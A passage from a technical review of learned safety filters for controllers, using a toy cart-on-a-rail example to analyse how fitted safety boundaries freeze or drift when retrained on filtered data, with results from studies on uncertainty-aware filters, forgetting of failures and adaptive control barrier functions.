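Choosing L is harder still. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with an overestimate and lowering it until the zone is a reasonable size, without going below the true value. But the zone grows as L is lowered, whether or not L is still above the true value, so its growth can't be used to tell when L is too low. They also suggest estimating L from the steepest changes in recorded data, but those data come from inside the zone, and the system may behave more abruptly outside it.

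### Limits of safe learning and premature stops

A boundary that has stopped moving may have reached the limit of what anyone can learn safely, or it may have stopped early because nobody collected informative data that were safely available. SEE's equilibrium is at that limit by construction because the method assumes that the team explores the whole zone, which does not happen in an ordinary deployment.

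Take the team that knows only that the brakes supply at least 0.625 m/s². Its barrier function is B = 1.00 − p − 0.8v², and the filter's condition for the cart becomes

u ≤ 0.625 × (γB/v − 1)

Inside the boundary, B is never negative, so the filter never requires braking harder than 0.625 m/s². If the nominal controller only pushes forward, the log contains no harder braking. The cart then slows exactly as the cautious model predicts, and the log contains no evidence that the brakes are twice as strong as the model assumes.

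One full stop from 0.40 m at 0.5 m/s would reveal that the boundary is too strict. The cart would come to rest at 0.50 m, or at 0.60 m if the brakes were as weak as the team feared. The filter would allow this test, but nothing prompts the nominal controller to propose it. Learning therefore stops prematurely because the system lacks persistent excitation.

A learned boundary can stay too strict because the team stopped testing too early or because learning reached the limit of what can be done safely. In the first case, informative tests inside the boundary are enough to move it. In the second, moving it requires a stronger assumption or evidence from outside the boundary. A team can tell the two cases apart by running the inside tests. If the boundary still does not move, it has reached the limit under the team's current assumptions, which may be any distance short of the true boundary.

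Even a perfect brake test would not by itself move the boundary of the filter trained on the overseer's takeovers, because that network learned only from labels. An engineer would have to convert the measurement into labels, for instance by calculating that a cart at 0.85 m moving at 0.5 m/s can stop in time and marking that state safe.

### Filters that also avoid unfamiliar states

Some recent filters keep the system away from unfamiliar states as well as dangerous ones, because a learned filter's scores can be badly wrong at states unlike its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example from a simulated car. The filter used a world model, a network that predicts how camera images will change. The training data did not include the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model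 was used to predict a path into that region, the car in the prediction jumped to a safe place instead, so a filter that relied on the prediction would rate the path safe.

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that learns from safe demonstrations alone, where the demonstrator decides what counts as safe. The method first trains a network to imitate the demonstrators and estimate how likely they were to take any given action. At each demonstrated state, it samples random actions, picks those the demonstrators were unlikely to take, and predicts the next state for each. It labels those next states unsafe and trains a barrier function with the usual penalties. An untried action therefore produces an unsafe label even when it is harmless.

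Tabbara and Sibai train conservative control barrier functions on both safe and unsafe recordings, with one added penalty. From each safe state, the method samples random actions and predicts the states they lead to. The penalty is a smoothed maximum of B over those predicted states, so training pushes their scores down, while the other penalties keep the scores of states in the data from falling. Tabbara and Sibai intend familiar states to score higher than unfamiliar ones, even if both are safe.

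Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next step and measure how much the predictions disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, their filter, UNISafe, treats the step as a failure and steers away from it in advance, as it does from known failures. They set the threshold on held-out runs. In the simulated tasks, the disagreement in a new run resembling the training data should, with 95 per cent probability, stay below the threshold for at least 95 per cent of the steps.

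*V-OCBF* (Tayal, 2025) addresses the same unreliability during training by updating its barrier function only through actions the dataset supports. Tayal reports substantially fewer safety violations than with baseline methods.

#### Gains in safety

UNISafe reduced failures substantially in several tests. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a real Jenga tower, this time with a filter switched on. The tower fell in 82 per cent of replays with a filter that ignored uncertainty and in 8 per cent with UNISafe. In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, across 1,000 starting positions. It failed in 41 per cent of runs without a filter, 30 per cent with the filter that ignored uncertainty and 20 per cent with UNISafe.

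Tabbara and Sibai tested a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit and five controllers. Their conservative filter cut the average violation score from 1.49 to 0.59, where a value below 1 counts as safe, and reduced the average reward by about 6 per cent. An ordinary neural barrier function raised the violation score to 2.34. In a navigation task from camera images, a controller trained by imitation collided in 36 per cent of runs without a filter, 6 per cent with the ordinary function and none with the conservative one. In a simpler version using exact positions, both functions prevented every collision, so the conservative function's extra penalty prevented no additional collisions.

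In the same image-based task, an in-distribution barrier function also cut the imitation controller's collisions, from 36 to 14 per cent. In the version with exact positions, however, it cut the controller's success rate from about 96 to 10 per cent. Tabbara and Sibai explain that the recorded paths there lay close together, so many states the method labelled unsafe overlapped with states the recordings showed to be safe. They were testing a rival's method and found it sensitive to its settings, so the figures may understate what it can do, but a filter that prevents most successes as well as most collisions has a boundary that is too strict.

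#### Effects on freezing

Avoiding unfamiliar states can strengthen a freeze at the edge and inside it. At the edge, a plain neural network fitted to the cart's log might rate 0.5 m/s at 0.82 m as safe simply because of how it extrapolates. That guess would be unjustified, but it would let a cart through and produce a new record. Penalties on unfamiliar states are meant to prevent such guesses. If the team retrains an in-distribution barrier function on the filtered log, the method can label the states the old filter blocked as unsafe only because they are missing from the data.

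Inside the boundary, the same rule can block the tests that would correct a premature stop. Suppose the log contains only gentle braking. UNISafe scores the state and action together, so full braking at 0.40 m may count as unfamiliar, and the filter may block it even though nothing there is dangerous.

None of the experiments described here measured this effect. Each filter learned from a fixed dataset, and none of the tests retrained it on records from its own operation. There are, however, signs of the drawbacks of too much caution. In the block task, UNISafe overrode 37.7 per cent of actions, against 7.2 per cent for the filter that ignored uncertainty, and 8 per cent of its runs timed out, against 1 per cent. In a simulated driving task, Seo and colleagues had to switch off the uncertainty penalty by hand outside the mapped area. Driving there was safe but unfamiliar, and the filter would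 otherwise have discouraged the car from avoiding the obstacle.

Seo and colleagues used the same driving task to test what a filter can learn from data that resemble a filtered log. They generated 1,000 runs in which the car acted at random but took only safe actions at the true boundary, much as it would under a perfect filter. They then added between 0 and 1,000 purely random runs, some of which crossed the boundary. The score below is the average of the filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

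| Random runs added | Ignoring uncertainty | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Treating unfamiliar states as failures helped most when the data contained no crossings of the safety boundary, and made no difference with 1,000 random runs. Ten random runs gave UNISafe most of the improvement it got from 1,000, although only 0.6 per cent of the states in the whole dataset were then unsafe. Those crossings do no harm in simulation, but on the cart some of them would be falls.

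Seo and colleagues suggest that future work could instead use their uncertainty score as a reward for visiting states the model cannot yet predict. The filter would then need a rule for deciding which unfamiliar states are worth visiting and which it must still forbid. SEE's rule adds a new state-action pair to the zone only when every next state still possible under the model is safe.

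## How the boundary estimate drifts without new evidence

A fitted boundary can move without any new evidence about the true one. This happens when a team keeps retraining the filter on the running system's log, because the mix of records changes while the rail and the brakes stay the same. Old failures drop out of the training data, which lets the fitted boundary move outward. Interventions that the team logs as unsafe examples move it inward. If the log no longer determines one of the parameters behind the boundary, noise can move it either way.

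### Old takeovers leave the training data

Suppose the cart's filter trains on a fixed-size buffer of 10,000 records, 200 of which are takeovers from the trial runs. With the filter on, the cart adds 1,000 records a day, none of them takeovers. How fast the old takeovers disappear depends on which records the buffer discards to make room for new ones.

| Day | Takeovers left if the oldest records go first | Takeovers left if new records overwrite random ones | Takeovers left if nothing goes |
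|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 of 10,000 | 200 of 10,000 | 200 of 10,000 |
| 5 | 100 of 10,000 | about 121 of 10,000 | 200 of 15,000 |
| 10 | 0 | about 74 of 10,000 | 200 of 20,000 |
| 90 | 0 | almost certainly 0 | 200 of 100,000 |

The table assumes that the takeovers are spread evenly through the buffer. If they were the oldest records, the first rule would delete all of them on the first day.

Keeping every record only slows the loss, because a network trains on small random batches. A batch of 256 records contains about five takeovers on day 0. On day 90 there is on average one takeover for every two batches, and 60 per cent of batches contain none.

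The training penalties determine which way the edge moves. For simplicity, suppose the margin ε is 0.02 m and retraining can only shift B_fit up or down by a constant. At 0.5 m/s, the safe label at 0.79 m has a B_fit of 0.01 m and the takeover label at 0.81 m has −0.01 m. Each is 0.01 m short of its margin, so shifting B_fit either way reduces one penalty and increases the other. Once the takeovers are gone, raising B_fit reduces the penalties on safe states and recorded steps without increasing any other.

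The filtered cart keeps producing safe records with B_fit just above zero, so each refit raises B_fit by about 0.02. The first refit moves the edge at 0.5 m/s from 0.80 to 0.82 m. The cart then runs up to the new edge, and the next refit moves the edge to 0.84 m. After five refits the edge reaches the true boundary at 0.90 m. The sixth puts it at 0.92 m, and a cart whose controller keeps pushing forward rolls off the end at about 0.2 m/s.

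The first five refits improve the filter only by accident, because each one opens a new strip before any cart has shown that the strip is safe. The fifth refit looks the same in the log as the sixth. A real network is more flexible than a function that only slides, so its boundary might move less or move unevenly. But with no unsafe labels, a B that is a positive constant satisfies all three penalties, and a filter using it would never intervene.

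### Agents that forget their failures

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018; first version 2016) describes this cycle in controllers rather than filters. An agent learning by trial and error comes to avoid a failure, stops experiencing it, forgets it and then fails again.

Their simplest test resembles the cart. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes past 1. Each move shifts it by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size. The player can solve the game by going left above a certain threshold and right below it. An agent using a deep Q-network, which estimates the long-run reward of each action, quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed to moving right in every state. On a task of balancing a pole on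 a cart, the same kind of agent settled at a constant failure rate.

Lipton and colleagues point out that an agent with a lookup table would not forget, because it stores its estimate for each state separately. In a network, all states share the same weights, so training on common states changes the estimates for rare ones. Sampling uniformly from the agent's whole history does not prevent this, because failures still shrink to a tiny share of that history.

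Their remedy is intrinsic fear, a second network trained to predict how likely a failure is within the next few steps. When the agent fails, the algorithm puts the last k states into a danger store and the earlier ones into a safe store. Half of each training batch for the fear network comes from each store. The main network then learns towards the target

reward + best estimated value of the next state − λ × predicted chance of failure

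where λ sets how strongly fear counts. On the slope, with k = 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. On three Atari games the agents earned more reward than ordinary ones, although on one of them they failed about as often.

On the pole-balancing task, performance depended on k, the number of states before a failure that are labelled dangerous. With a short k, some runs survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear network predicted danger only for the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues therefore labelled the last 20 states. These labels mark closeness in time to a failure, so they match the true boundary only if k happens to match the number of steps before failure at which recovery becomes impossible.

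They also tried showing the ordinary agent its past failures more often, without a fear network, and it did no better. The fear penalty can itself lower the average reward, but by at most λq if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction q of its time in danger states. With q at 1 per cent, that limit is 0.005 for λ = 0.5, the value they used on Atari, and 0.4 for λ = 40.

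#### Forgetting under a filter

An agent can forget its failures while a filter blocks all of them. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four hours and block any action that would cause a catastrophe. A network called the Blocker learned to imitate those decisions and then acted as the filter. In Pong, they defined a catastrophe as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen, and the Blocker prevented every case.

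The agent, however, still attempted the catastrophic action about once every 100,000 frames. After it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to that action still swung between one in a billion and 0.3. To find out whether random exploration or continued learning was responsible, Saunders and colleagues switched each one off.

| How the agent chose actions | Still learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
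|---|---|---|
| At random, by its probabilities | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most likely action | Yes | 0.079 |
| At random, by its probabilities | No | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | No | 0 |

Removing the randomness alone did not help, whereas stopping the learning did. They concluded that the agent was forgetting.

The Blocker did not forget, because it was trained once and never updated. The experiment therefore gives direct evidence of forgetting in controllers but only indirect evidence of it in filters. A retrained filter runs the same risk, because it is also a neural network and its training data thin out in the same way.

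Permanently ending the filter's training removes that risk but leaves the filter's mistakes in place. In another game, Road Runner, an early Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent found a corner at the top of the screen where the Blocker did not detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to what it was without a filter. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

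Lost examples take much longer to replace later. At the start of the Pong experiment, one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, and the person needed 0.8 seconds for each observation, so collecting 120 catastrophes took about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, the rate was closer to one in 100,000, and collecting 120 would have taken 110 days.

### A separate store for failures

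The usual remedy is to store failures separately so that new safe records can't displace them. The evidence that this helps is mixed.

Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, trained a simulated car that still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of steps. They saved the starting position of every episode that ended badly and began some later episodes from those positions. The car drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve. Restarting from these positions deliberately produced new crashes, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real rail.

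In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) split their training data into safe and unsafe parts to prevent forgetting. They gave the main rival method the same split for fairness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the split's effect.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, describe a safety filter whose critic is a group of five networks that predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay on its feet over a short horizon. They argue that failures become rare as the controller improves, so a critic trained on recent data would forget earlier kinds of failure. To prevent this, they store safe and unsafe data separately and draw 80 per cent of each training batch from the unsafe data.

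On flat ground with random pushes, Ju and colleagues' critic missed 8.0 per cent of unsafe episodes, while a rival fall predictor missed 16.8 per cent. But the critic raised false alarms in 7.4 per cent of safe episodes, compared with 1.6 per cent for the rival. The two predictors differ in their labels and in how they handle uncertainty, and Ju and colleagues did not test their critic with a single store, so we can't tell from these figures what the separate stores contributed.

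#### The effect on the cart's edge

A separate store also moves the boundary. A classifier trained in the usual way learns the odds of danger in its batches rather than in the world. If 2 per cent of the cart's records are unsafe, the true odds are 0.02/0.98. In batches that are 80 per cent unsafe, the odds are 0.8/0.2, or 196 times higher. The classifier would then estimate about a 66 per cent chance of danger for a state whose true chance is 1 per cent. This makes the boundary stricter wherever safe and unsafe records overlap.

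The edge can also drift inward if the team protects only the unsafe store. The cart's old safe record at 0.79 m and 0.5 m/s comes from a trial run and will eventually drop out. The filtered cart holds 0.5 m/s only up to 5 cm before the fitted edge, so the newest safe records at this speed end there. Suppose each refit puts the edge halfway between the last safe record and the takeover at 0.81 m. The edge then moves from 0.80 m to 0.78, 0.77 and 0.765 m, and settles at 0.76 m. Keeping the old safe records nearest the edge prevents this.

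A permanent store keeps wrong labels as well as right ones. The takeover at 0.81 m was a false alarm, and as long as it remains in the store, the estimated boundary stays below 0.81 m.

#### Protecting the weights instead

Another approach keeps the network close to its earlier weights. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the training loss:

Σ (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the old value of weight i, and F_i measures how much the network's earlier outputs depended on that weight. Weights that mattered to those outputs become hard to change, while the others can still change freely.

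In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on a simulated running robot with a speed limit, removing or restoring one of its legs every million steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning broke the speed limit most, with a total violation score of 7,368. Constrained policy optimisation, which is designed to respect constraints, cut that score to 496 but had the worst forgetting score, 0.588 against 0.242. Combining weight protection with a penalty for speeding reduced violations to 393 and forgetting to 0.180, but earned about a fifth less reward than the ordinary method.

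The combination completed only 14 per cent of tasks on a robot arm that had to avoid tipping a coffee mug, compared with 89 per cent for ordinary learning. Coursey and colleagues measure forgetting by lost reward or task success, so we cannot tell from their figures whether a fitted safety boundary would stay in place.

### Filter activations as unsafe labels

A team with few failures left in its data may instead label every state where the filter intervened as unsafe. In the cart example, this moves the estimated boundary inward at every refit.

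With γ at 10 per second, the filter first stops a cart from holding its speed when B_fit falls to v/γ. At 0.5 m/s that is 0.05, so a filter with its edge at 0.80 m first intervenes at 0.75 m. The team logs that state as unsafe, and the last safe record at 0.5 m/s lies just before it. The refitted edge therefore goes to 0.75 m. The new filter intervenes at 0.70 m, and the next refit puts the edge there. If b is the current edge and F(b, D(b)) the refitted one, then

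F(b, D(b)) = b − v/γ

Unlike the freeze described earlier, this process has no fixed point as long as the controller keeps pushing the cart forward. At 0.5 m/s, the edge reaches 0.30 m after ten refits. At 0.25 m/s, each refit moves it by 2.5 cm.

Several things can slow the creep:

- **Old safe records.** The trial runs reached 0.79 m safely, and those records contradict the new labels until the buffer deletes them.
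- **A stricter logging rule.** If the team logs only the cases in which the filter demanded braking of at least 1.0 m/s², the first step shrinks to about a fifth. It disappears only if the team logs nothing short of full braking.
- **A controller that stays back.** If its task ends at 0.60 m, the cart never triggers a filter with its edge at 0.80 m, and the edge stays put.

Training the controller on the filter's corrections has a similar effect. Saunders and colleagues penalised the agent for each blocked action, and Ju and colleagues added a term that pulls the controller's actions towards the filtered ones. The controller then triggers the filter less often, which leaves fewer false labels. But it also learns to stay within a boundary that may be too strict, and the drop in activations can hide this error.

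Storing unsafe records permanently makes self-labelling worse, because false labels are never removed. The boundary estimate can drift even without logged activations if the team retrains an in-distribution barrier function, which can label states unsafe merely because they are missing from the filtered log.

The creep is calculated rather than observed, because none of the experiments described here retrains a filter on its own activations and tracks the edge. Several of them avoid the problem by taking labels from elsewhere. The critic of Ju and colleagues learns from episodes in which the simulated robot actually failed, as does the fear network of Lipton and colleagues. Saunders and colleagues used human judgements, as did Xu and colleagues. These labels can also be wrong, as the cart's takeovers are, but retraining the filter does not by itself add more wrong labels.

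### Parameters the data no longer identify

The boundary estimate can also drift when the team calculates it from a model of the system's physics estimated from the log. Researchers in adaptive control, where a controller adjusts its own parameters as it runs, have dealt with this problem for decades. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) explain that learning in this field means getting the parameter estimates to converge to their true values. This convergence requires persistent excitation.

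Suppose a measurement y depends on unknown parameters θ through y = φᵀθ, where φ is a list of known signals. The signals are persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T and α such that, for every time t,

∫ from t to t+T of φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ α I

where I is the identity matrix. Put differently, for every combination of parameters, the data from any window of length T must carry at least a fixed amount of information about it.

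The cart decelerates at θ₁c + θ₂, where c is the brake command from 0 to 1, θ₁ is the strength of the brakes, and θ₂ is a constant pull from friction or a slope. The true values of θ₁ and θ₂ are 1.25 and 0, and φ is the pair (c, 1). If every stop in the log uses c = 0.4, the log measures only the sum 0.4θ₁ + θ₂, which is 0.5 m/s². A cart with θ₁ = 0.625 and θ₂ = 0.25 would produce the same log. At full braking it would decelerate at 0.875 m/s² instead of 1.25 m/s², and at a speed of 0.5 m/s its point of no return would be at about 0.86 m instead of 0.90 m.

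If c is always 0.4, the smallest eigenvalue of the integral is 0, so the condition fails. If the cart spends half its braking time at 0.4 and half at full braking, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.06T and the condition holds. Because the condition applies to every window, one hard stop at the start of the deployment isn't enough.

#### One update law that leaves the estimate alone

The basic adaptive law changes the estimate in proportion to the prediction error e:

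dθ/dt = −k e φ

Each change to the parameter estimates is along φ, so any combination of parameters that the signals never excite keeps its starting value. Suppose the team begins with the cautious guess θ₁ = 0.625 and θ₂ = 0, which puts the edge at 0.80 m. After enough stops at c = 0.4, the estimates settle at about 0.71 and 0.22. They predict those stops perfectly, but they put full braking at 0.93 m/s² and the edge at about 0.865 m, where it stays. A fitted boundary freezes in the same way when the log lacks informative data.

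#### Another that lets noise move it

Engineers often use least squares with a forgetting factor when they expect the parameters to change. This method reduces the weight of all old data each time a new reading arrives. Suppose the team starts with the correct values and the method discounts old data by 1 per cent per stop. After 1,000 stops at c = 0.4, the information about the unexcited combination falls from 1 to about 0.00004.

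Now one stop uses c = 0.41, and the sensor reads 0.01 m/s² too high. This reading carries about 0.00009 of information on the neglected combination, twice as much as all the earlier data together. Because the command is only 0.01 above the usual one, the error looks like brakes that are 1 m/s² stronger at full command. The estimate moves by about two-thirds of that. The new estimates are 1.92 for θ₁ and −0.27 for θ₂, which put full braking at 1.65 m/s² and the edge at 0.924 m, beyond the point of no return. If the sensor had read 0.01 m/s² too low, the estimated edge would have moved to 0.853 m.

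With a step size of 0.1, the same reading would change the basic law's estimate of full braking by only about 0.001 m/s². Both laws start from the same uninformative log, but a tiny error produces a dangerous boundary only under the law that discounts old data.

#### Drift and bursting

The basic law can also drift once its own estimate steers the system. Consider a controller that must hold x at zero in the system dx/dt = ax + u + d, where a is unknown and d is a disturbance. It applies u = −kx and raises the gain k according to dk/dt = x². Without a disturbance, x goes to zero and k stops growing. With a constant nonzero d, x settles near d/(k − a) and never reaches zero. The gain then rises forever, roughly as the cube root of time, because the law raises k whenever x is nonzero, whether the cause is the disturbance or a gain that is too low.

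This is parameter drift. Performance improves while it happens because x shrinks as k grows. With a = 1 and d = 0.1, k passes 15 after about a day. If the motor responds with a delay of 0.1 seconds, the loop becomes unstable at about that point, and x begins to oscillate with growing amplitude.

In adaptive laws whose parameters can move in both directions, the oscillation supplies the missing excitation. The estimates return to reasonable values, the oscillation dies out, and the drift begins again. Engineers call these outbreaks of oscillation bursting. The cart goes through a similar cycle. Its estimated edge drifts outward until the cart rolls off, and the fall supplies a new unsafe label.

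According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, researchers had found by the 1980s that the standard laws were unreliable under bounded disturbances or when the model left out some of the dynamics. The remedies were either to keep the law and choose persistently exciting command signals, or to change the law, for example by adding a term that pulls the parameters back towards a chosen value. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare the second kind of remedy to regularisation in machine learning, and elastic weight consolidation has the same form.

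### How far the comparison with a neural boundary goes

The comparison is exact when B is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and the team trains the weights with small gradient steps. If a feature is zero at every recorded state, its weight gets no update, just as in the basic adaptive law. For example, the weight of a feature that is nonzero only near 0.5 m/s at 0.85 m never changes while the filter keeps the cart away from there. The comparison also holds for adaptive CBFs, which calculate the filter's condition from running estimates of physical parameters.

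Weight decay, a common addition to network training, shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Like the term that pulls parameters back, it moves even weights that no data support. In the weighted sum, the weights that made B negative in the blocked region shrink towards zero, so the warning there gradually weakens.

The comparison is limited for a neural network. Its features change during training, so training on states up to 0.75 m can alter B at 0.85 m even under plain gradient steps. The Pong agent's swinging probabilities show how large such side effects can be. Many settings of a network's weights also produce the same function, so there is no single true set to converge to, and the theorem that persistent excitation leads to the true parameters does not apply.

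Third, an adaptive controller continuously measures its prediction error, whereas a filter gets no outcome label for a state it blocks, no matter how much the cart varies its speed in other states.

An engineer can detect this drift, whichever mechanism causes it, by keeping a fixed list of test states, such as 0.5 m/s at every centimetre from 0.70 to 1.00 m, and calculating B_fit for all of them after each refit. If the edge has moved and the log contains no new failures, near-failures, takeovers or brake measurements, the change came from the training process.

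## Whether safety needs an accurate boundary

The worry about a filter that cuts off its own data consists of four claims, each leading to the next:

1. The filter keeps the system away from the true boundary.
2. No data therefore arrive from there.
3. Errors in the fitted boundary there therefore go uncorrected.
4. The system is therefore less safe or less useful than it could be.

Claims 1 to 3 have exceptions, but they are a good description of the cart with its edge at 0.80 m. The step from them to claim 4 is weaker. A filter can be wrong about much of the boundary without changing what the machine does, and control engineers have designed filters that keep a machine safe even while their estimates of its physics remain wrong.

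### Exceptions to the claims about data

A filter keeps a system away from the true boundary only where the fitted boundary is too strict and the nominal controller pushes against it. Where the fitted boundary is too permissive, the filter lets the system cross the true one. If the cart's task ends at 0.60 m, the filter never acts, and switching it off would not add any records from further along the rail.

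Data collected well inside the boundary, such as a full stop at 0.40 m, can also provide information about the boundary if a formula or a continuity assumption links the two places. The third claim applies mainly to strict errors, and retraining can shift even those.

The three claims are all true when the filter is hard, its edge is too strict, the controller keeps trying to cross it, and the team has only labels to learn from. The cart meets all four conditions.

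### Accuracy where one controller needs it

A learned constraint need not be accurate everywhere if it guards only one nominal controller, as Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, prove. They start from the viable set, which contains every pair of a state and an action after which the system can still avoid failure forever. A filter built on this exact set would choose a*, the viable action nearest to the proposal. A learned constraint makes the filter choose the same actions if it meets two conditions at every state from which failure is avoidable:

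- it allows a*;
- it forbids every non-viable action that is at least as close to the proposal as a* is.

The actions it must forbid form the critical set. If π(s) is the controller's proposal in state s, a non-viable action a is critical when

|a − π(s)| ≤ |a* − π(s)|

The constraint can be wrong about every other action.

When the cart is at 0.90 m and moving at 0.5 m/s, the only viable action is full braking at 1.25 m/s². If the controller proposes to hold that speed, the critical set contains every weaker braking action and every acceleration up to 1.25 m/s². If the motor could deliver 2 m/s², wrongly allowing that acceleration would do no harm, because full braking is closer to the proposal. At 0.40 m, holding the speed is viable, so the critical set is empty and the constraint only has to allow the proposed action.

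Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, observe that existing safe-learning algorithms learn about the safety of all decisions to ensure convergence. Massiani and colleagues consider learning the whole viable set very wasteful of samples and often unnecessary. They also conclude that an estimate of this set does not always have to be cautious, since it can include non-viable actions that the filter would never choose.

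#### The exploration this requires

The learner can follow the nominal controller, taking the nearest allowed action when the current estimate forbids a proposal. When the estimate allows no action, the learner may take any action, including the one the controller proposes. The controller's proposals keep leading the learner to critical actions until the estimate excludes those actions, so the learner doesn't need to explore separately.

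Massiani and colleagues tested this on a simulated "hovership", a toy system with one state variable and one action. They modelled the constraint with a Gaussian process, using an algorithm from *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019). The initial estimate was conservative, and the learner ran 20 episodes of at most ten steps.

| Nominal controller | Samples | Share of the viable set missing from the final estimate |
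|---|---|---|
| A fixed straight-line rule | 196 | 43% |
| Random actions | 197 | 9% |

With the fixed rule, the learned filter's actions differed from the ideal filter's by an average of 2 per cent of the action range, and by at most 10 per cent, even though the estimate left out much of the viable set. With random proposals, every non-viable action is critical, so the learner had to find nearly the whole boundary.

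The learner with the fixed rule also failed four times, the last in episode 15. Heim and colleagues likewise guarantee safety only after learning, although they report that using the estimate during learning greatly reduces failures. On the cart, each such failure would be a fall.

#### What this means for the cart

The theorem removes most of the worry about parts of the boundary that the controller never pushes against, but not about the band from 0.80 to 0.90 m, where the controller does push. At 0.82 m, the controller proposes holding 0.5 m/s, which is viable, but the fitted filter forbids it. The filter therefore breaks the condition that it must allow the nearest viable action. The cart stays safe because the filter also forbids every critical action, but it stops short of what an ideal filter would allow.

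The hovership's safety estimate could grow beyond its cautious initial value because a Gaussian process generalizes to nearby actions and the learner was free to try them. A team that moves the cart's estimated safety boundary only when recorded data contradict it gives up that kind of exploration.

### Safety without knowing the parameters

Adaptive control barrier functions make a different case against claim 4. They apply when the state changes according to

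dx/dt = f(x) + F(x)θ + g(x)u

where θ is a list of unknown constants, such as drag coefficients, and F(x) describes how they act on the system. The CBF condition then contains the unknown term ∇B · F(x)θ. A robust CBF replaces it with the worst value in a known range. An adaptive CBF uses a running estimate of θ instead and updates it while the system operates.

Earlier adaptive CBFs stayed safe but kept some unnecessary caution that only persistent excitation could remove, according to *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025). Three recent methods address that caution in different ways.

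#### Caution that shrinks with informative data

Gutierrez and Hoagg (2024), in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vanishing Conservativeness Under Persistency of Excitation*, estimate θ by least squares over a sliding window of recent data. They also compute a number ν that is never smaller than the distance between the estimate and the truth. The filter uses the estimate but tightens the condition by

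‖∇B · F(x)‖ × ν

This margin covers the worst effect the remaining error could have. Since ν never increases, the margin at any given state never grows. Under persistent excitation, ν goes to zero and the filter's condition becomes exact. Otherwise, ν can stop at a positive value, which leaves the filter safe but more cautious than necessary. The proof assumes exact measurements, so it does not rule out the noise-driven drift that affects least squares with a forgetting factor.

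They simulated a pendulum with five unknown friction and spring coefficients. Its safe limit was 45 degrees on either side, and the desired swing reached 99 per cent of that limit. When the filter and the controller both used the updated estimates, the pendulum followed the desired swing. When the filter kept its initial estimate and margin, it held the pendulum back near both ends of the swing, even though the controller's estimates had converged.

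In a second simulation, a wheeled robot drove past two obstacles on a slope. The parameter estimates converged in every version of the test, but the robot settled at its target only when its filter and controller both used them.

#### Caution that shrinks without informative data

Fisher and colleagues add a reference model, an idealised version of the system that runs inside the controller. The controller adapts so that the real system follows the model, and the gap between them shrinks to zero even if the parameter estimates never converge. The filter keeps the model far enough from the edge to cover the gap:

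B(model) ≥ |B(real system) − B(model)|

This inequality implies that B is never negative for the real system. As the gap closes, the buffer disappears, leaving only a constant margin that the engineer can make as small as desired. A second version of the filter also handles actuators of unknown strength. It applies the worst-case condition near the edge, the idealised one further inside and a blend of the two in between.

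Fisher and colleagues simulated a weight on a spring and damper that had to follow a path leading into a pillar and stopping inside it. Two earlier adaptive methods kept the weight at a distance from the pillar that depended on how uncertain the spring and damper parameters were at the start. Both new filters let it get much closer. The second new filter's commands jittered because the simulated controller updated only 100 times a second. Adding a procedure that narrows the parameter ranges as data arrive made the filters less cautious and reduced the jitter.

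#### An estimate that becomes pessimistic near the edge

Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, proves safety with an energy function that contains the term

−ln(B / (1 + B))

This term goes to infinity as B goes to zero. Kamaldar chooses the update law for the estimate so that the unknown error cancels out of the energy's rate of change. The energy can then grow only at a finite rate, so it cannot become infinite in finite time, and B stays positive. The proof does not require the estimate to approach the true value.

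One part of the update law is proportional to −(∇B · F(x))ᵀ / (B(1 + B)), which grows as the system nears the edge. It moves the estimate towards values under which the system would approach the edge faster, whether or not this brings the estimate closer to the truth. The filter then corrects more strongly.

Kamaldar compared the method with a robust CBF in three simulations:

- **Adaptive cruise control.** The car had unknown drag and had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. The adaptive filter came within 0.17 m of the limit and the robust one within 2.81 m. The average distances from the limit were 0.53 m and 6.27 m. The near-constant speed carried too little information, so the drag estimates never converged, but the car stayed safe.
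- **A robot in a steady drift.** It reached its target in 7.42 seconds with the adaptive filter and 8.40 seconds with the robust one. The curved path around an obstacle varied enough for the estimates to converge.
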